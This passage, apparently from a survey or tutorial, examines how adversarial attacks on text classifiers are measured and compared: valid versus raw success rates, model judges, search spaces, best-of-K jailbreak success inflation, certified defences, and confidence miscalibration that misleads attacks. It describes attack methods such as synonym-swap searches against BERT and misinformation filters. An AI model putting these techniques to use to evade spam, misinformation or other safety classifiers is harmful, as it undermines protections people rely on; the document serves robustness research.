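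| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder: success rate | Universal Sentence Encoder: valid success rate | SPE: success rate | SPE: valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 68.3% | 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 65.6% | 45.9% |
| MR | 96.4% | 41.5% | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | 90.5% | 7.2% | 87.4% | 36.7% |

According to the paper's summary, up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but the Yelp results with the Universal Sentence Encoder imply 92%. The samples are small, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. On MR, readers accepted about 43 of 100 texts, which puts the valid success rate between roughly a third and a half (Wilson interval 34% to 53%).

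SPE lowered the ordinary success rate on every dataset but raised the rate of valid successes. This is possible because an attack stops at its first success. If that text is invalid, the attack misses any valid one it might have found a few queries later. Judging the texts after the run therefore measures how often the attack produced a valid success, which may be less often than it could have.

SPE may have had an advantage on the reviews, because its seven classifiers include one trained on Yelp reviews and another on the sentiment of film reviews. It partly works as a second sentiment classifier that rejects changes of sentiment. But it also improved the results on tweets, so this can't be the full explanation.

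The results also support Hauser and colleagues' objection to very strict thresholds. Herel and colleagues ran TFAdjusted on MR with three encoders, and it succeeded on at most 12.6% of the reviews. Ordinary TextFooler had a valid success rate of 41.5%, so the strict checks evidently blocked many texts that these annotators would have accepted.

### Language models as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to label adversarial examples that had fooled BERT. Their "consistency rate" is the share of these examples that GPT-4o gave the original label. For LBA, it was 66.2% on MR, 87.4% on AG News, 94.7% on Yelp and 91.9% on IMDB. LBA succeeded on 90.7% of MR texts, so its valid success rate on MR is about 60% by this standard.

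GPT-4o was also asked whether it fully understood each text. On AG News, it answered yes for only 15.5% of LBA's texts, although it gave 87.4% of them the original label. The topic of a news item can evidently remain recognisable even when the text is hard to follow.

The GPT-4o judge is useful partly because LBA doesn't optimise for it. LBA chooses between candidates using sentence similarity, grammar errors, perplexity and the share of changed words, and Guo and colleagues compare attacks on the same four measures. With 50 queries per MR text, LBA's texts had an average perplexity of 209, compared with 304 for TextHoaxer's, and LBA changed 14.0% of the words while TextHoaxer changed 21.6%. But GPT-4o gave the original label to almost the same share of texts from both attacks, 66.2% for LBA and 66.1% for TextHoaxer. LBA had a clearer lead on IMDB, with 91.9% to TextHoaxer's 88.8%.

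A model judge makes mistakes, and GPT-4o's labels matched the original labels on only 91.5% of unaltered MR texts. More seriously, an adversarial example can mislead the judge as well as the target. The same paper attacks a model it labels GPT-4o and changes its answer on 71.7% of MR texts. If the judge has similar weaknesses, some of the texts it rejects are valid successes that misled both models, and the consistency rate is too low.

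Ten volunteers agreed with the original label on 62.8% to 70.4% of MR texts, depending on the attack, which is close to GPT-4o's results. But the volunteers judged texts from runs with 100 queries instead of 50. A better test would give people and the model the same texts and report how often their judgments match on each one.

### One score for success and similarity

BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, builds similarity into the score itself:

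score = label change × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

The BODEGA score multiplies three factors. The first is 1 if the attack changes the classifier's label and 0 if it doesn't. The other two, semantic similarity and character similarity, range from 0 to 1 and compare the altered text with the original. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. The CheckThat! 2024 lab used the score in a shared task where teams attacked misinformation classifiers.

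The average counts failed attacks as zero, but a low average doesn't show whether the attack failed often or changed the texts too much. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the texts, and the two similarities multiply to 0.9 for each success. Another succeeds on 90% of the texts, but its similarities multiply to only 0.5. Both average 0.45, although the first produces close copies and the second may be producing nonsense.

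Character similarity can also give a higher score to a change that reverses the meaning than to one that keeps the sentiment. Changing "This movie is so good" to "This movie is so bad" takes three character edits, for a similarity of 1 − 3/21 = 0.86. Multiplying this by the Universal Sentence Encoder's meaning similarity of 0.90 gives a score of 0.77. Replacing "good" with "tasty", which is odd but still positive, takes five edits and scores 0.69. BODEGA uses a different model for meaning, BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings and may handle opposites better. The character factor would still be higher for "bad" than for "tasty", and it would also lower the score of a faithful paraphrase in different words.

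### Valid for which attacker?

Morris et al. and Dyrmishi et al. both accept that the right standard depends on what the attacker wants. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone sharing an illegal copy of a document doesn't need to hide the changes, because the people downloading it already know about them. Fake news has to convince its readers, so clumsy wording may ruin it. Dyrmishi et al. therefore ask researchers to state which system an attack targets and justify their criteria accordingly.

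This is a good reason not to require every attack to reach a rating of 4 out of 5 or a similarity of 0.98. Some attackers don't need to be subtle. But whatever the attacker's purpose, an attack that changes the correct label should not count as a success. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, a classifier that labels it negative is correct, and counting this as a successful attack makes the classifier look less robust than it is.

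A change that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but could change the correct label.

Reporting labels, meaning and suspicion separately is therefore more informative than combining them into one verdict. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label, but readers suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of the texts. An attacker who only needs the sentiment to survive could therefore use about 86% of them, while one who also needs to avoid suspicion could use between 24% and 39%, depending on how many of the unsuspected texts also kept their label.

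## Comparing scores across attacks and datasets

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with a search that ranks words by deleting them one at a time, as TextFooler's does. It succeeded on 33.7%, 91.9% or 54.3% of the reviews, depending on which replacement words it could use and which filters they had to pass. The search was the same in all three cases, but if three papers had reported these results under different attack names, readers might well have thought one attack was nearly three times as good as another.

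### Changing the search or the search space

The experiment paired ten searches with three search spaces. The replacement words came from a space of word vectors, from WordNet, or from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning. These are the success rates against BERT on Yelp:

| Replacement words | Filters besides part of speech | Ranking by deletion | Least successful search | Most successful search |
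|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Word similarity, sentence similarity (BERTScore) | 33.7% | 29.9% | 47.2% |
| HowNet | Sentence similarity (BERTScore) | 91.9% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| WordNet | Sentence similarity (Universal Sentence Encoder) | 54.3% | 53.7% | 74.9% |

Changing the search space changes the success rate by 58 points when the search method is fixed at ranking by deletion, while changing the search method changes it by 17 to 24 points when the search space is fixed. Even replacing words in random order succeeds more often with HowNet (72.3%) than the best search does with word vectors (47.2%).

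The synonym source doesn't explain the whole gap, because the filters differ too. Yoo and colleagues set every similarity threshold to 0.9, but 0.9 on one scale may be much stricter than 0.9 on another. They also checked word similarity only for synonyms found with word vectors, because dictionary words don't always have a vector and they assumed a curated dictionary would supply similar words anyway. HowNet's 91.9% therefore comes from a different vocabulary and one fewer filter, and human readers would probably reject some of the extra successes.

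The search method can also change which synonym source is more effective, so a ranking found with one search may not hold for another. On MR, replacing words in random order fools BERT more often with WordNet (53.4%) than with HowNet (48.8%). Plain greedy search reverses the order, with 59.4% for WordNet and 78.6% for HowNet. HowNet probably offers more substitutes per word, since greedy search made 214 queries per success with HowNet and 69 with WordNet. A thorough search gains more from a larger choice of substitutes.

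Two search methods with similar success rates can differ in how many words they change. Yoo and colleagues found that, with HowNet on Yelp, ranking by deletion succeeded on 91.9% of reviews and the widest beam search on 95.6%. On the reviews that every search method attacked successfully, ranking by deletion changed 5.1% of the words and the beam search changed 2.4%.

### TextFooler against the genetic attack

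Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. Against an LSTM on IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and the genetic attack 97.0%. Against a different classifier on SNLI, the rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. TextFooler also changed fewer words on both datasets, so a reader could reasonably conclude that its search was better.

But the two attacks also had different filters. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler accepted replacements with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. TextFooler also filtered altered texts with a sentence encoder, and the genetic attack used a language model. To find out whether the search or the filters explained the difference, Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR texts under the same filters, once with TextFooler's filters and once with the strict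 filters of TFAdjusted.

| Filters | Greedy search: success rate | Genetic search: success rate | Greedy search: average queries | Genetic search: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate under both sets of filters, by 3.9 and 1.4 points. Switching filters changed the rate by more than 80 points. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's published lead came from its more lenient filters, not its search.

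They didn't repeat the original comparison, which used other classifiers and datasets, so this conclusion is partly an inference. But Yoo and colleagues' results support it, since the genetic search beats ranking by deletion in 14 of their 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and search space. The 1.4-point lead under strict filters is weaker evidence on its own, because it is within the 2.8-point margin for two independent samples of 1,000 texts.

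The genetic search's higher success rate doesn't make it the better choice, because it used 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under loose filters and 164 times as many under strict ones. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text would probably prefer the greedy search. The genetic search isn't the best option when many queries are allowed, either. Yoo and colleagues found that it used more queries than the widest beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations but succeeded more often in only one.

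Two attacks can use the same filters but enforce them differently. The original genetic and particle swarm attacks combine parts of different altered texts without checking whether the result still passes the filters. Yoo and colleagues added that check to their versions so that the same rules applied to every search.

### One attack on five datasets

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 texts from each of five classification datasets. Four appeared in earlier sections, and the fifth, Fake News, contains full articles labelled real or fake. The success rates below are calculated from accuracy before and under attack.

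| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

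The accuracies under attack on MR, AG News and IMDB are too close to rank with samples of this size. Accuracy is clearly lower on Yelp and clearly higher on Fake News, but the datasets differ in several ways at once, so the table isn't enough to identify the cause.

Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack, and on each dataset BERT does hold up better than the two older classifiers they tested. But clean accuracy doesn't explain the differences between datasets. BERT's clean accuracy is almost the same on Yelp and Fake News, yet its results under attack are worst on Yelp and best on Fake News.

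The 80.3% success rate on Fake News also averages over two classes with very different results. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make BERT label a real article fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article real. Someone spreading fake news needs the harder change, so the average probably overstates the danger from that attacker.

**Text length** has a clear effect on queries and a less consistent one on success. Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT, using ranking by deletion, allow a comparison between two sets of reviews with the same two labels:

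| Replacement words | MR: success rate | Yelp: success rate | MR: queries per success | Yelp: queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 17.0% | 33.7% | 29 | 189 |
| HowNet | 53.6% | 91.9% | 59 | 364 |
| WordNet | 54.0% | 54.3% | 40 | 238 |

Yelp reviews are about 7.5 times as long as MR reviews, and the attack needs 6 to 6.5 times as many queries on them. Plain greedy search needs 17 to 23 times as many.

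The success rate nearly doubles with word vectors and rises by 38 points with HowNet, but barely changes with WordNet. A longer review has more words to replace, and each swap alters a smaller share of it, so the same sentence-similarity threshold may allow more swaps. But a longer review also usually contains more evidence for the right label. These effects could roughly cancel out with WordNet, though the experiment doesn't test that.

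Longer texts may be easier to attack when queries are unlimited but harder when queries are scarce. When PivotAttack was limited to 100 queries per text, it fooled BERT far less often on Yelp than on MR, whose texts are shorter.

Comparing Yelp with MR also doesn't isolate the effect of text length, because Yelp has 560,000 training texts and MR about 9,000, and BERT is far more accurate on Yelp. A better test would group the texts of one dataset by length, or attack both full and shortened versions of the same reviews.

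Researchers sometimes remove the shortest texts. For SST-2, *PivotAttack* uses only sentences of more than ten tokens, because the limit on changed words allows too few changes in shorter ones. It lists the dataset's average length as eight. Its SST-2 success rates therefore describe unusually long sentences and are not directly comparable with rates from a paper that sampled the whole dataset.

**Truncation** means that the classifier receives only the beginning of a long text. The BERT model in *PivotAttack* receives the first 256 tokens. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens in one pass, so even at that limit it couldn't process a whole 885-word article from Fake News.

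Suppose a classifier processes only the first 256 words of an 885-word article, counting one token per word. An attack that ranks every word by deletion uses 629 queries on words that the classifier never processes. If the attack then changes 26 of the first 256 words, that is about 10% of the classifier's input but only 2.9% of the article. The attack would be different on a classifier with a longer limit, even for the same article. For a fair comparison, the cut-off should be the same, or at least reported.

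**The number of classes** matters because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *PivotAttack* includes a Yahoo dataset of questions on ten topics, which are about as long on average as the Yelp texts. With 100 queries, the attack fooled BERT on 39.7% of the Yahoo texts, four times the rate on Yelp. Reaching any of nine wrong labels is presumably easier than reaching the only wrong label on Yelp. But BERT's clean accuracy was also only 79.1% on Yahoo, compared with 96.5% on Yelp, so it may have been less confident in its correct predictions.

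A researcher could separate these explanations by merging the ten topics into two groups and rescoring the same run. A change from "Science & Mathematics" to "Computers & Internet" would no longer count as a success if both were in the same group. If the success rate stayed high, the number of classes would not be the main reason.

**Label noise**, meaning wrong labels in the dataset, affects accuracy under attack and attack success rate differently. If 50 of 1,000 texts have the wrong label, a classifier that is always right scores 95%, and the attack program skips the 50 texts on which the classifier disagrees with the dataset. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed 95%, but the attack success rate is unaffected. If another classifier has learned to repeat 20 of the wrong labels, the attack may count as successful when it changes those 20 answers to the correct ones, which is probably easy.

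Datasets differ in how they are labeled. According to Jin and colleagues, Yelp's labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. This leaves out three-star reviews, which would be the hardest to label. A dataset that includes mixed opinions is likely to have more debatable labels, and so more texts where it is unclear whether a changed prediction is a mistake.

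### Copies of the same classifier

Two papers that report results for attacks on "BERT on MR" usually use separately trained copies of the model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Copies trained with different seeds can have nearly the same clean accuracy but fail on different altered texts.

These papers give little evidence of how much the success rate varies between separately trained copies of the same classifier. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training seeds in one experiment but don't report the spread. *PivotAttack* gives averages over three runs, also without a spread, and doesn't make clear whether each run used a newly trained classifier.

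Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR as 86.6% in one table and 91.1% in another. The lower figure matches the rate calculated from Jin and colleagues' accuracies, as do the IMDB and Yelp figures in the same table. Morris and colleagues therefore probably took the lower figure from the original run and got the higher one by rerunning the attack in TextAttack. If so, the drop under TFAdjusted's filters should be measured from 91.1% to 10.6%, which is slightly larger than the drop from 86.6% that they report.

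The same named attack, on the same dataset and type of classifier, gave results 4.5 points apart. That is more than the 3.9 points between the greedy and genetic searches under TextFooler's filters. The difference may come from the trained copy of the classifier or from the library's version of TextFooler, which has looser settings than the published one.

Reporting the spread would help readers judge such gaps. Suppose five copies of one classifier have success rates of 78%, 81%, 83%, 85% and 88%. The average is 83% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. The difference between two copies picked at random would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so a four-point difference between a single pair is almost no evidence of which training method or model is more robust. Testing more texts on the same two copies wouldn't solve this.

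Differences in training data can be harder to spot. *PivotAttack* reports clean accuracies on MR of 85.0% for BERT and 97.6% for DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. It would be surprising if the smaller model were that much better. Its training data may have included SST-2, which reuses sentences from MR, and so contained some of the test texts with their labels. The attack had a lower success rate against DistilBERT (33.5%) than against BERT (47.5%), but this may reflect differences in training data rather than model design.

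### Language models as classifiers

When a language model is prompted to classify texts, its predictions depend on the prompt, so the prompt is part of the target classifier. In *PivotAttack*, the sentiment prompt is an instruction to answer 0 for negative or 1 for positive, while the Yahoo prompt lists ten topics and includes example questions with their answers. The paper calls both set-ups "zero-shot", although that term usually means the prompt has no examples. Comparing scores between the two datasets therefore also compares two kinds of prompt.

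The Yahoo results show that a success rate can mislead when the prompt works badly. PivotAttack succeeded on 93.5% of the texts it attacked against Qwen2.5 with this prompt, and on 46.2% against the fine-tuned version. But the prompted model's clean accuracy was only 23.7%, so its success rate covers less than a quarter of the texts. Its accuracy under attack was about 1.5%, compared with 34.4% for the fine-tuned model, whose clean accuracy was 64.0%. The paper presents the high success rates as evidence that zero-shot models are highly vulnerable. On Yahoo, however, the prompted model performed poorly even before the attack, and a better prompt might change both its clean accuracy and the success rate.

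*PivotAttack* drops texts that a model refuses to answer, so its scores for Gemma and Qwen may also cover different texts. Researchers can avoid this by comparing models only on texts that all of them answered.

Language models can also label the same text "positive" on one query and "negative" on the next, because they usually choose each word at random, weighted by its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely word, and the researcher can use it to switch the randomness off.

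An attack that makes many queries benefits from this even if its changes do nothing. Suppose a model gives the wrong label to a certain review 1% of the time. An attack submits 100 versions that are no more misleading than the original. The chance that at least one gets the wrong label is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The attack program would record a success and stop. Submitting the successful text again, say 20 times, would usually show that the model still labels it correctly. A useful baseline is to submit the unaltered text as many times as the attack submits altered texts and count how often the label changes.

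### When two success rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make success rates comparable. They study jailbreaking, where a human or automatic judge decides whether each attack worked, but the argument applies equally to classifiers.

One approach to comparing attack success rates treats each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity. For a text classifier, this might be the chance that an attacker with given abilities can make the classifier mislabel a text from a given source without changing the text's correct label. Comparing two rates then requires "conceptual coherence", meaning that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities, and "measurement validity", meaning that each rate measures its own quantity accurately.

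The number of tries can easily break the first condition. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

success within K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a probability p = 5% of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten tries and 92% with 50. The increase comes from the extra tries, not from a better attack, so these percentages measure something different from the per-try success rate.

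Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods allowed one method 392 tries per request and the other only one. Their success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

Converting a one-try success rate into a best-of-K rate requires knowing how the success rate varies across texts. Suppose one classifier has a 10% chance of failing on every text at each try, while another always fails on 10% of texts and never on the rest. The attack's one-try success rate is 10% against both, but with 20 tries it succeeds on 88% of texts against the first and still only 10% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they raised the temperature.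 The average one-try rate stayed at about 20% over most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of none.

When a classifier always gives the same text the same label, extra tries can still come from the random starts of label-only attacks. A researcher may run such an attack several times and count a text as solved if any run succeeds. Running several different attacks on each text has a similar effect if any success counts. Counting this way is a sensible measure of what a persistent attacker could do, as long as the attacks being compared get the same number of tries and the query count includes all of them.

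Errors in deciding what counts as a success can break the second condition. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is on average

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where t is the share of true successes that the judge counts and f is the share of true failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, however, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%.

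In a text attack, the filters and the changed label do the judging. Suppose an attack finds a valid success on 40% of the texts in each of two datasets, and the program counts all of these. Of the remaining texts, it also counts 30% in one dataset and 70% in the other, because their altered versions fool the filters as well as the classifier. The measured rates are

0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 58%

0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 82%

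The 24-point difference comes entirely from invalid successes. This could happen in practice, since annotators in Herel and colleagues' tests accepted about 43% of TextFooler's successes as valid on MR but only 8% on Yelp.

Using identical settings everywhere doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the same procedure can measure different things in different settings. For example, a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.9 may rule out most single-word swaps in a 20-word review but hardly any in a 150-word one. They also note that different procedures can measure the same thing. An attack on English and French spam needs a different synonym list for each language, but the results could still be comparable if readers applied the same standard to both.

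They also warn against comparing sets of prompts whose difficulty hasn't been matched, which they compare to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Most text datasets have the same problem. A higher success rate on Yelp than on AG News doesn't show that sentiment is easier to attack than news topics, because other reviews or other topics might give the opposite result. But if a company samples the emails and comments that its filter receives, and the attack and the standard of validity are comparable, a difference between the success rates does show that the filter is more exposed on one than on the other, whatever the cause.

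### An audit of two papers

Two hypothetical papers each introduce an attack on BERT. Paper A reports a success rate of 92% (446 of 485 attacked texts), and Paper B reports 60% (258 of 430). Both use the standard formula. Here is how the experiments differ:

| | Paper A | Paper B | What to equalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 500 Yelp reviews | 500 MR reviews | The same texts, with the same cut-off for long ones |
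| Classifier | Own copy of BERT, 97% clean accuracy | Own copy of BERT, 86% clean accuracy | The same trained copies, with several seeds |
| Replacement words | HowNet, sentence filter only | Word vectors, strict word and sentence filters | The same words and filters, enforced the same way |
| Answers from the classifier | Confidence scores | Labels only | The same access |
| Queries per text | No limit | 200 | The same budgets |
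| Random starts | Three, any success counts | One | The same number |
| Share of words changed | No limit | At most 10% | The same cap |

Paper A's three starts may explain some of the gap. If every review were equally hard and the starts were independent, its attack would need a success rate of only 57% per start to reach 92% in three, because 1 − 0.43³ ≈ 0.92. If every start succeeded on the same reviews, the rate per start would be 92%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two, a range that includes Paper B's 60%. Paper A could settle this by reporting the result of each start.

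The successes may also differ in quality. Suppose readers judge a sample from each paper by the same standard and accept half of Paper A's texts and 80% of Paper B's. The valid success rates are then 46% and 48%. This removes Paper A's lead but doesn't show that Paper B's attack is better, because the two attacks were tested on different texts and classifiers with different query limits.

The other settings to equalise depend on the claim. If Paper A claims a better search, both searches need the same replacement words and filters, as in Morris and colleagues' experiment. If it claims a more dangerous attack overall, each attack can keep its own, since choosing them well is part of the design. Readers then have to judge both sets of altered texts by one standard, and the attacks still need the same classifier, original texts, budgets and number of starts.

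Comparing the two attacks also requires deciding whether the test classifier should return confidence scores. Paper A's attack may not run without them, while Paper B's can ignore them. A test with scores available would show which attack does better against that classifier, but not how Paper A's attack performs against a filter that returns only "spam" or "not spam". For that filter, Paper B may be the only one of the two with a usable result.

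## Comparing defended classifiers

A defence is a change to a classifier, its training or its inputs, made so that attacks fail more often. If the TextFooler attack succeeds less often on a defended classifier, there may be fewer adversarial examples to find, or TextFooler may be worse at finding them. Accuracy under attack can rise by the same amount in both cases, but in the second case a better attack would undo the gain.

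### What a failed attack leaves open

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly both in their original form and in every altered version in the search space. An attack tries only some of those versions, so accuracy under attack can be higher than worst-case accuracy but never lower.

Certified accuracy approaches the same quantity from below. It is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that no change from a stated set can alter the label. Proofs can fail on texts that are in fact safe, so

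certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

All three must refer to the same classifier, texts and permitted changes. If certified accuracy is 40% and accuracy under attack is 60%, robustness is undecided for 20% of the texts, which no attack has broken and no proof covers.

Synonym swaps can produce quadrillions of versions of a twenty-word review, too many to test individually, so a proof has to cover them all at once. This is easy for a classifier that adds up a score for each word and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Suppose "superb" and its permitted synonyms score between 0.9 and 2.2, "moving" and its synonyms score between 0.2 and 1.1, and the other words are fixed and total −0.6. The lowest possible total is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5, so no combination of swaps can make the label negative.

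Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks by passing such ranges through the network layer by layer. Li and colleagues list versions for LSTMs from 2019 and for Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, from 2020. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so a safe text can fail certification. This happens because the calculation does not track how quantities are related. For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −2 to 2.

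Random masking allows a different kind of proof. RanMASK hides most of the words in many copies of a text and lets the copies vote on the label. A changed word can only affect the copies that show it. If a text has L words, each copy shows k of them and an attacker replaces d words, the share of copies that show at least one replacement is

exposed share = 1 − C(L − d, k) / C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the worst case, every exposed copy switches to the same wrong label. The correct label is certain to keep its majority if its original share of the vote is more than 50% plus the exposed share. Here are the results for a 44-word news item when each copy shows four words, or about 10%:

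| Words replaced | Exposed copies | Vote share needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 89.4% |
| 6 | 45.6% | 95.6% |
| 7 | 51.3% | No proof possible |

In practice, the program estimates the vote share from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

The gap between the two bounds on worst-case accuracy can be very wide. In Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, attacks could replace up to 30% of the words in an AG News text, or 13 words out of 44. This simple proof covers at most six, so its lower bound for a text of that length is 0%. The upper bound from TextFooler is 47.9% across the AG News sample, against a RanMASK classifier that hides 90% of the words and takes a vote. A certificate for six words is still useful, but it covers fewer replacements than the benchmark allows.

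Other certificates depend on a list of synonyms, and an attacker can use a different list. Li and colleagues tested three synonym-based defences, first with the defences' own synonyms and then with the attacker's. Giving the defences the attacker's list raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. SAFER, which classifies randomly reworded copies of a text, is the only one of the three with a certificate. Developers can't control which synonyms an attacker uses, so Li and colleagues recommend testing defences without access to the attacker's list.

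### A benchmark with four caps

Before 2021, papers on defences used attacks with different synonyms, word limits and query limits, so their results were hard to compare. Li and colleagues gave every attack the same four caps:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
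- It may make at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for a 44-word news item.

The comparison covers ordinary BERT and 11 defended versions, each attacked with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger (which changes both words and characters). Each accuracy under attack was measured on 1,000 random test texts. The table shows some of the results on AG News.

| Training or defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
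|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial examples added to training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

PGD and both versions of FreeLB are forms of adversarial training. BERT converts each word into a vector, and these methods shift the vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier to still give the right label. This is much faster than generating altered texts to train on, but the shifted vectors may not correspond to real words.

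PGD adds 5.7 points of accuracy under TextFooler and 12.2 under BERT-Attack, but only 3.2 under TextBugger, which is within the margin of error for two independent samples of this size. Testing PGD with BERT-Attack alone would show more than twice the benefit of testing it with TextFooler alone.

FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on how far the vectors may shift. It has the best result of any defence under TextFooler, but six of the other ten, including the original FreeLB, beat it under BERT-Attack. Some of those differences are small enough to be chance, but RanMASK's 7.7-point lead is too large for that. RanMASK also has lower clean accuracy than FreeLB++.

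A defence's strength also depends on its settings. In a separate test, Li and colleagues varied the limit on PGD's shifts. BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a limit of 0.01 and 45.2% with a limit of 1. If PGD is a weak baseline in a paper, the reason may be a weak setting.

Results also vary between studies. FreeLB++ adds 32.4 points under TextFooler in the table, but only 11.5 in Islam and colleagues' tests of BERT on the same dataset. Undefended BERT scored 46.7% under attack in their tests, compared with 19.1% in the table. Their FreeLB++ version of RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of only 33.4%, so the training had evidently failed, and they left it out of the RoBERTa comparison.

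### Do the caps flatter the defences?

The limits on similarity, synonyms and changed words restrict which altered texts count. They are justified because an attack that replaces most of a text's words has probably changed its meaning. Li and colleagues also argue that defences can't be expected to resist attacks without such limits. This is a weaker reason, because attackers won't stay within a limit just because the defence would fail beyond it.

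A query limit instead restricts the attack's effort, so a defence can look better simply because the attack ran out of queries. In this benchmark, the limit probably mattered little to the three attacks, which averaged between 307 and 662 queries on AG News. It had more effect on the choice of attacks, because Li and colleagues left genetic and particle swarm searches out of the main comparison after finding them slow and ineffective within the limit in preliminary tests.

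The way the caps were set could also favour the defences. Li and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary BERT with increasing numbers of synonyms and set the cap at 50, where accuracy had almost stopped falling. A defended classifier's accuracy might well keep falling beyond 50, because the attack has to try more synonyms to find one that works. Repeating this test on each defended classifier would show whether the cap was high enough.

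In 2023, Gupta and colleagues instead set no limit on queries, reasoning that this is the hardest condition for a defence. But their five attacks all use greedy searches, which can't make use of unlimited queries. The researchers also noted that there was no established protocol for testing the robustness of text classifiers.

### When confidence scores mislead the attack

TextFooler relies on small changes in the classifier's confidence to choose which words to replace. A defended classifier can hide those changes without changing any of the labels it assigns.

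Before a classifier reports its confidence, it gives each label a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into percentages:

confidence in label c = exp(l_c / T) / sum over all labels i of exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the logit for label c, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A temperature below 1 pushes the top label's confidence towards 100%, and a high temperature pulls all the labels towards equal confidence. Neither changes which label has the highest confidence.

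In the invented film review, the classifier was 91% confident that the original was positive and 58% confident after the attack deleted "superb". These percentages correspond to gaps of 2.31 and 0.32 between the two logits. At a temperature of 0.01, the gaps become 231 and 32, and both confidences are so close to 100% that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. Deleting "superb" or any other word then appears to make no difference, so TextFooler has no basis for ranking the words. But the classifier would still mislabel the version with "wondrous" and "stirring".

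Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MR with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Making an ordinary classifier overconfident in this way raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. To undo the distortion, they chose a new temperature that made the confidences fit the correct labels on a separate set of texts. They then ran TextFooler on this recalibrated copy and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident classifier. Its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

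A developer can cause the same problem by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, rescales the gradients that update the model during training. Raina and colleagues found that this rescaling makes a classifier extremely overconfident even without adversarial training.

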